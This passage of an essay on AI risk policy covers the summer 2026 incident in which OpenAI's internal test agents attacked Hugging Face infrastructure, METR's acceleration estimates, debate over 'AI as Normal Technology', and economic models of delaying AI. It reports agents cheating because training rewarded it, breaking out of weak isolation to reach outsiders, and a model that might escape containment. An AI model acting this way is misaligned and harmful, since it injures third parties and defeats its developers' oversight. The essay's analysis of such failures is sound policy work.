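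The investigators could do this work because OpenAI agreed to it, whereas American officials who investigate air crashes do not need an airline's permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a more regular process, in which companies would log every case of agents clearly acting against the intentions of their developers or users and submit the most serious to deeper investigation.

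The reasons for the agents' behaviour are less clear. OpenAI blames both their training and its own missing safeguards. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. But OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it adds to its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.

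Kapoor and Narayanan think this was mainly a security failure that known methods of control would have prevented. Many AI safety researchers think it was mainly an alignment failure, meaning that the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended. Stronger isolation would solve the problem if weak isolation caused it. But if training teaches models to cheat, they may keep cheating after release, when nothing isolates them. OpenAI is working on both problems, which seems wise while nobody knows which matters more.

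Some harms have no single event for investigators to study. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much harm social media feeds have done, so the companies have had less reason to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

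### Repairs before the next trial

OpenAI's first repair failed within days. Its staff rebuilt the service that the agents had crashed, but tests resumed before they understood the behaviour that caused the crash, and the problem was still there. OpenAI responded more thoroughly the second time, pausing one stage of training for its newest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A developer can therefore delay the next trial until it has learned from the last one, but it loses time to competitors.

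The trials are coming faster at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the pace of progress at a leading developer. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

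The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders also cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

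Faster progress makes a slow repair less useful. Suppose developers take six months to find and correct a flaw in how they train models. At the earlier pace, the models would advance by six months' worth of progress during that time. At twice that pace, they would advance by a year's worth, and the correction might no longer suit them. They would advance by just under seven months' worth at the low end of METR's range and by over seventeen at the high end. Repairs have to speed up as much as progress does to avoid falling further behind.

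The speed of repair matters especially in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI often favours defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them. Google, for example, had built language models into its tools for testing open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor were less sure by September 2026, when they wrote in an essay on the summer's incidents that it was plausible that better agents would upset the balance between attack and defence. They called for urgent action to help defenders.

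Using AI to find software flaws faster makes software safer only if people can also fix them, because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been repaired. To fix a flaw, maintainers have to understand it, change the code and make sure that nothing else breaks, and then users have to install the new version. AI can speed up some of this work.

### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest argument that society will have time to learn from AI failures. The paper also classes electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, because both transformed society over decades while people kept control of them, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

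Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often confuse: new AI methods, products that use them, and the adoption of those products. A method can improve quickly, but adoption depends on people and organisations changing how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. To benefit, they had to rearrange their factories around production lines and give workers different jobs.

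Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help a doctor who has not yet spotted the disease. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next product. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely put thousands of them on the road until a few had driven well.

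Slow adoption works as a series of small trials. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips, its owner will switch it off and its makers will redesign it, long before anyone trusts a similar system with a factory. They accept that a system might behave well only until it has gained enough power to do harm. But they treat deception as an engineering problem and note that AI also helps people detect it.

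They also argue that some precautions would make society more fragile, namely "nonproliferation" policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on publishing models. If most products depend on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them exposes everybody, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. A defence that relies on keeping AI from people who would misuse it also fails as soon as someone steals or leaks a model. And if only a few companies have powerful models, fewer outside researchers can study them.

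Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defenses an attacker has to get past. A good email filter stops a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Controls on dangerous biological materials work against terrorists whether or not they use AI. These protections do not depend on predicting what the next model can do, which is the advantage Wildavsky claimed for resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is also the right response to diffuse harms, which build up without a catastrophe.

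Their position differs from Thierer's because they want safety regulation wherever companies can leave others to bear the harm from their mistakes. They cite driverless cars as an example of regulation that worked, where Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They also support whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, which overlap with Winter and Bullock's proposals. They acknowledge that one part of their plan, making powerful models widely available, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control if they turned out to be wrong.

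In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But after more than a year of rapid progress, they have kept to the main argument that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. AI may discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find better ways to run them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

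Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This gap is relevant to METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks. But AI can speed up research without writing a good paper by itself if it takes over the parts that are easy to check, and METR's estimate suggests that it already has.

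### Harm before release

The argument about adoption is persuasive for hospitals, cars and most other uses of AI, where somebody has to decide to trust a system before it can do much damage. But slow adoption limits what a model can do only while the model stays where its developer put it. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because nobody there had chosen to use the model that drove the attack, which was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

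Kapoor and Narayanan conceded this point in September. They wrote that they had given too little attention in *AI as Normal Technology* to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as computer security. They had originally written that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects, because risks came mainly from deployment. But the speed of progress matters a good deal if a model can do harm during testing.

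Another difficulty for *AI as Normal Technology* is that slow institutions delay repairs as well as harms. The human bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe, including software maintainers, hospital managers and legislators, slow the spread of defences against AI as well as its spread through the economy. They have much less effect inside a laboratory, where, according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

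This is partly an argument for resilience, since someone has to start strengthening defences early. Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor agree. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the view that AI is merely a new tool but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

Mark MacCarthy and David Beier conclude that governments should regulate AI development itself. In October they noted that most AI safety discussion concerns what happens after release, whereas the summer's attacks happened before outsiders had access to the main model. They accept that better isolation might have contained the model. But every isolated environment has weaknesses, and a capable enough model might escape from the best one available. Developers should therefore postpone dangerous experiments until they have adequate controls. Because no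 company wants to wait alone, MacCarthy and Beier call for policymakers to oversee the creation of science-based rules for AI experiments.

Their argument does not depend on the possibility of extinction, and they call the summer's media coverage of that possibility a distraction. The argument therefore has an advantage over many others for AI safety laws, because opponents cannot dismiss a past attack as speculative.

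Critics of precaution could reply that the attacks happened during tests of how dangerous the models were. If governments made such tests too difficult, developers would know less about their models when they released them, which is Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error". This is a good argument against banning tests, but not against rules about how to run them. Wildavsky wanted people to sample the unknown in small doses, and isolation and monitoring keep the doses small. OpenAI thought it was running a small trial, but its agents could reach the whole internet.

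### Which AI harms people can learn from

The table applies the four conditions to seven kinds of harm. The pandemic and the loss of control are hypothetical.

| Harm | Survivable | Visible in time | Attributable | Correctable before the next trial | Can people rely on trial and error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car crashes. | Yes, for society | Yes | Yes | Yes. The company can change the software, and a regulator can suspend its licence. | Yes |
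| An airline's chatbot invents a refund policy. | Yes | Yes, when the customer claims the refund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot misleads users who do not notice. | Usually | Often not | Only if someone has kept the conversation | Only if someone finds the error | In dispute |
| AI gradually increases inequality or distrust. | Probably | Slowly | Hardly | Slowly, once many people depend on it | In dispute |
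| Agents attack outsiders during a developer's tests. | So far | Late, in the summer of 2026 | Yes, from the developer's records | Not the first time at OpenAI | In dispute |
| Someone uses a published model to start a pandemic. | Perhaps not | Too late for many victims | Perhaps never | No. Nobody can recall the copies. | No |
| People permanently lose control of AI. | No | Perhaps only afterwards | Perhaps, but it would not help | No | No |

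Crawford's objection applies fully only to the last row, but trial and error would work almost as badly for the pandemic, which might meet none of the four conditions even if most people survived. In both cases, people have to act before the first error, so the arguments about ruin and option value become relevant.

Among the disputed harms, misleading answers would be easier to find if developers checked samples of conversations instead of waiting for complaints. The case for resilience is strongest for inequality and distrust. These have many causes, and a rule that applied before release would probably not deal with them much better than trial and error does, because nobody can test for them in a laboratory.

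Attacks during development are the most important disputed case, because they could become much worse as models improve. Evidence over the next year or two could settle part of the disagreement. If developers catch such incidents within hours and fix the cause before they train the next model, Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism will look right. If victims keep discovering the incidents before developers do, MacCarthy and Beier will have the better argument.

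## How much AI delay is worth: economic models

Philosophers and economists have modeled how much a delay to AI is worth, describing the losses from precaution more exactly than More or Thierer did. Their answers range from launching superintelligence at once, despite a high chance that it kills everyone, to waiting millions of years for a slightly safer version. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about whose lives count and how much extra wealth is worth, rather than from disagreement about AI.

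### Future generations or only the living

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated the loss from delay in its most extreme form. The cluster of galaxies around ours has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses the potential for more than 10 trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of the possible lives, the same expected loss as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Bostrom therefore thought that lowering the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay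 of more than 10 million years.

The result depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as people alive today. Bostrom noted at the time that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that second view. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now, rather than never, then raises life expectancy if:

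(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds at any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The answer differs so much from the one in 2003 because extinction would deprive a living person of about 40 years, but future generations of their entire lives.

The 97 per cent figure leaves out the option of launching later. Safety research during a delay may lower the risk, but people now alive have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without a 3 per cent yearly discount on future years of life.

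| Share of the remaining AI risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, discounted | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 80%, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
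| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

In Bostrom's 2026 model, if the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait 9.4 years. The risk at launch would still be about 19 per cent. Waiting one more year would cut it by nearly two percentage points, which the 2003 calculation treats as worth a delay of almost 20 million years. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper and says that the best launch date, all things considered, depends on factors he does not cover. Opponents of AI regulation who quote the 97 per cent figure without that qualification are citing a result that leaves those factors out.

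The 1,400-year figure comes from real death rates, but nobody knows whether superintelligence would bring such long lives, or how soon. The rates of safety progress are pure assumptions. The simplest model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, and when he allows for this, the best waiting time generally gets longer. People would also disagree about the launch date, because the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait for better odds.

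The paper's practical advice is more mixed than the mathematician Olle Häggström suggests in *full speed ahead*, where he reads it as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He would base the length of the pause on test results. This is a better argument for a power to delay release than for a ban on research. But the plan works only if the finished system stays contained during the pause, and the unreleased OpenAI model behind the July attack did not. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire by coming too early, moving the work to armies or less careful countries, or becoming a permanent ban.

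### Jones on growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) has three parts:

- **Growth and risk.** Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.
- **The utility function.** A person who consumes c gets utility u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ is 1. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero, and ū sets how good it is to be alive.
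- **The value of life.** Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones sets ū to match this.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in consumption. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the condition is:

1% × v < 10%

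People should therefore use AI until v rises from 6 to 10 and then stop. How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ. In the calculation below, c is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life | v = 6 + log c | v = 7c − 1 |
| Consumption when v = 10 | e⁴ ≈ 55 | 11 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.57 |
| Years of AI at 10% growth | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 1 − e^(−0.40) ≈ 33% | 1 − e^(−0.045) ≈ 4% |

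When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Even infinite wealth could then make a year of life only a sixth better than it is today, so people would not accept much risk of extinction to get it.

The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the condition fails from the start, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%, so people should stop at once whatever the value of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Economists can at least estimate γ from how people save and insure themselves, though nobody has observed how people value consumption 55 times higher than today's.

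His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start and lets AI lengthen lives as well. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
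|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because extra years, unlike extra consumption, do not lose value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, and half of that reflects the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth about a third more. A 75 per cent chance of four-thirds of the original value is worth the same as the original value, so the gamble breaks even at a 25 per cent risk of losing everything, before counting any growth.

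The best economic case for speed is therefore More's argument about ageing rather than Andreessen's about abundance. It depends on AI extending life, and More himself doubts that today's models will.

Jones's model also assumes that people who refuse the gamble give up the longer lives for good, so the 29 per cent does not count against waiting a few years for a safer system. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk further. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow pauses. In 2025 he reported an error in the code for his results on pausing. In the corrected results, some pauses are worthwhile.

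### Spending money instead of time

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will go ahead and asks what making it safer is worth. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. The calculation counts only people alive today.

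In Jones's main scenario, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 per cent. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend in this scenario is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them.

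The main scenario in the March 2025 draft is inconsistent with the value of life the draft assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch seems to come from measuring the value of a life in years of consumption but counting ten years of spending as one.

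Jones's initial comparison implies that spending 1 per cent of GDP on safety for ten years, or about $8,500 per person, breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk and less than a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk. Nobody has measured whether safety spending can achieve this, and Jones assumes its effectiveness rather than estimating it.

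### Learning while adoption spreads

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Industries can switch to it one at a time, but if a disaster reveals the harm, some of those that have switched cannot switch back. Each industry should therefore wait until this year's gain from switching exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with the technology.

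That expected loss shrinks as time passes without a disaster. If people start with a 20 per cent belief that the technology is the dangerous kind, which has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, then by Bayes's rule their belief falls to about 8 per cent after ten years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after twenty. The best path is to adopt slowly at first, starting where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up once people are fairly sure that none is coming.

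Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology should usually be adopted more slowly if it is improving faster. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid improvement increases the possible damage. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly matters by comparison. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each industry could correct this, and a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries could do so less exactly.

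These results depend on people learning about the danger at the same speed however few of them use the technology, an assumption Wildavsky would have rejected. If people learn mainly from use, faster adoption is generally better, especially where they can reverse it. Each assumption fits part of AI. Developers can find some dangerous abilities by testing, but nobody could have learned in a laboratory what social media would do to politics. The model also covers only disasters that the economy survives.

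### What the time buys

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a delay that developers spend on safety research. A regulator promises both a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe to roughly 1 per cent a month, and a development deadline, under which no stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late, since a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Whether a developer can meet both depends on how productive safety research is.

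Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project. Without safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all of a developer's computing power, each halving takes about three months.

Time needed for safety research: 17.2 months

Time available: 18 months at full speed + 12 months of delay = 30 months

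Lowest workable productivity: 17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 57 per cent of the assumed figure

If safety research is less productive than that, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy and has to accept more danger or a longer delay. That level of productivity is only a minimum, because the developer also needs computing power to build the models.

In Gan's solution, the developer does only safety research at first, then follows its original development plan. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a developer that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least about 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. At full speed, the chance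 of catastrophe is 75 per cent even if safety research is as productive as assumed.

A pause without safety research does much worse. Gan separates the danger of running existing models, which grows with every month, from the danger of training stronger ones, which depends on how far developers go and not on how fast. Such a pause raises the total risk because it adds months of danger from existing models and only postpones the danger from training stronger ones.

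Some safety gains require no delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a developer that keeps its development dates but moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller.

All these percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan does not present them as estimates. The productivity of safety research matters most, and nobody has measured it. The more robust result is that promises about danger and delay can conflict, so a regulator who makes both needs evidence of how productive safety research is.

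### If others go ahead anyway

A developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that even a huge danger does not slow anyone down in such a race, because a catastrophe hurts both sides equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever launches first has a 90 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000.

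You launch first: (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −10

Your rival launches first: −(0.1 × 1,000) = −100

Nobody launches: 0

If you are sure your rival will launch, you do better by launching first, even though you expect a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, launching first would give −910 and letting your rival launch would give −1,000. Launching first would still be better by 90, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision here. Tan calls the conditions in which developers launch despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

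With the same numbers, restraint is the better choice if your rival will wait as long as you do, because waiting gives you 0 and launching gives you −10. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. He replies that developers in that model choose before the race begins, whereas in his the race is already under way and each side expects the other to speed up. The two models therefore differ mostly in what rivals believe about each other, and an agreement with reliable inspections could change those beliefs.

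Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. His result depends on this assumption, which is a guess. If the two developers agreed to share the prize equally, each would have an expected payoff of −55 whoever launched first, and neither would have a reason to hurry. Sharing the prize is one of his two remedies. The other is to make the developer that causes a catastrophe liable for both sides' losses, but no company could pay for a catastrophe on that scale.

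Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because they don't shrink the prize. OpenAI's decision to pause part of its training after the July attack is some evidence against this, though one company's pause falls far short of an agreement. Tan expects inspections to work during most of a race but to become unreliable near the end, when a developer close to success has the most to gain by breaking away. He therefore wants both inspections and an agreement to share the prize.
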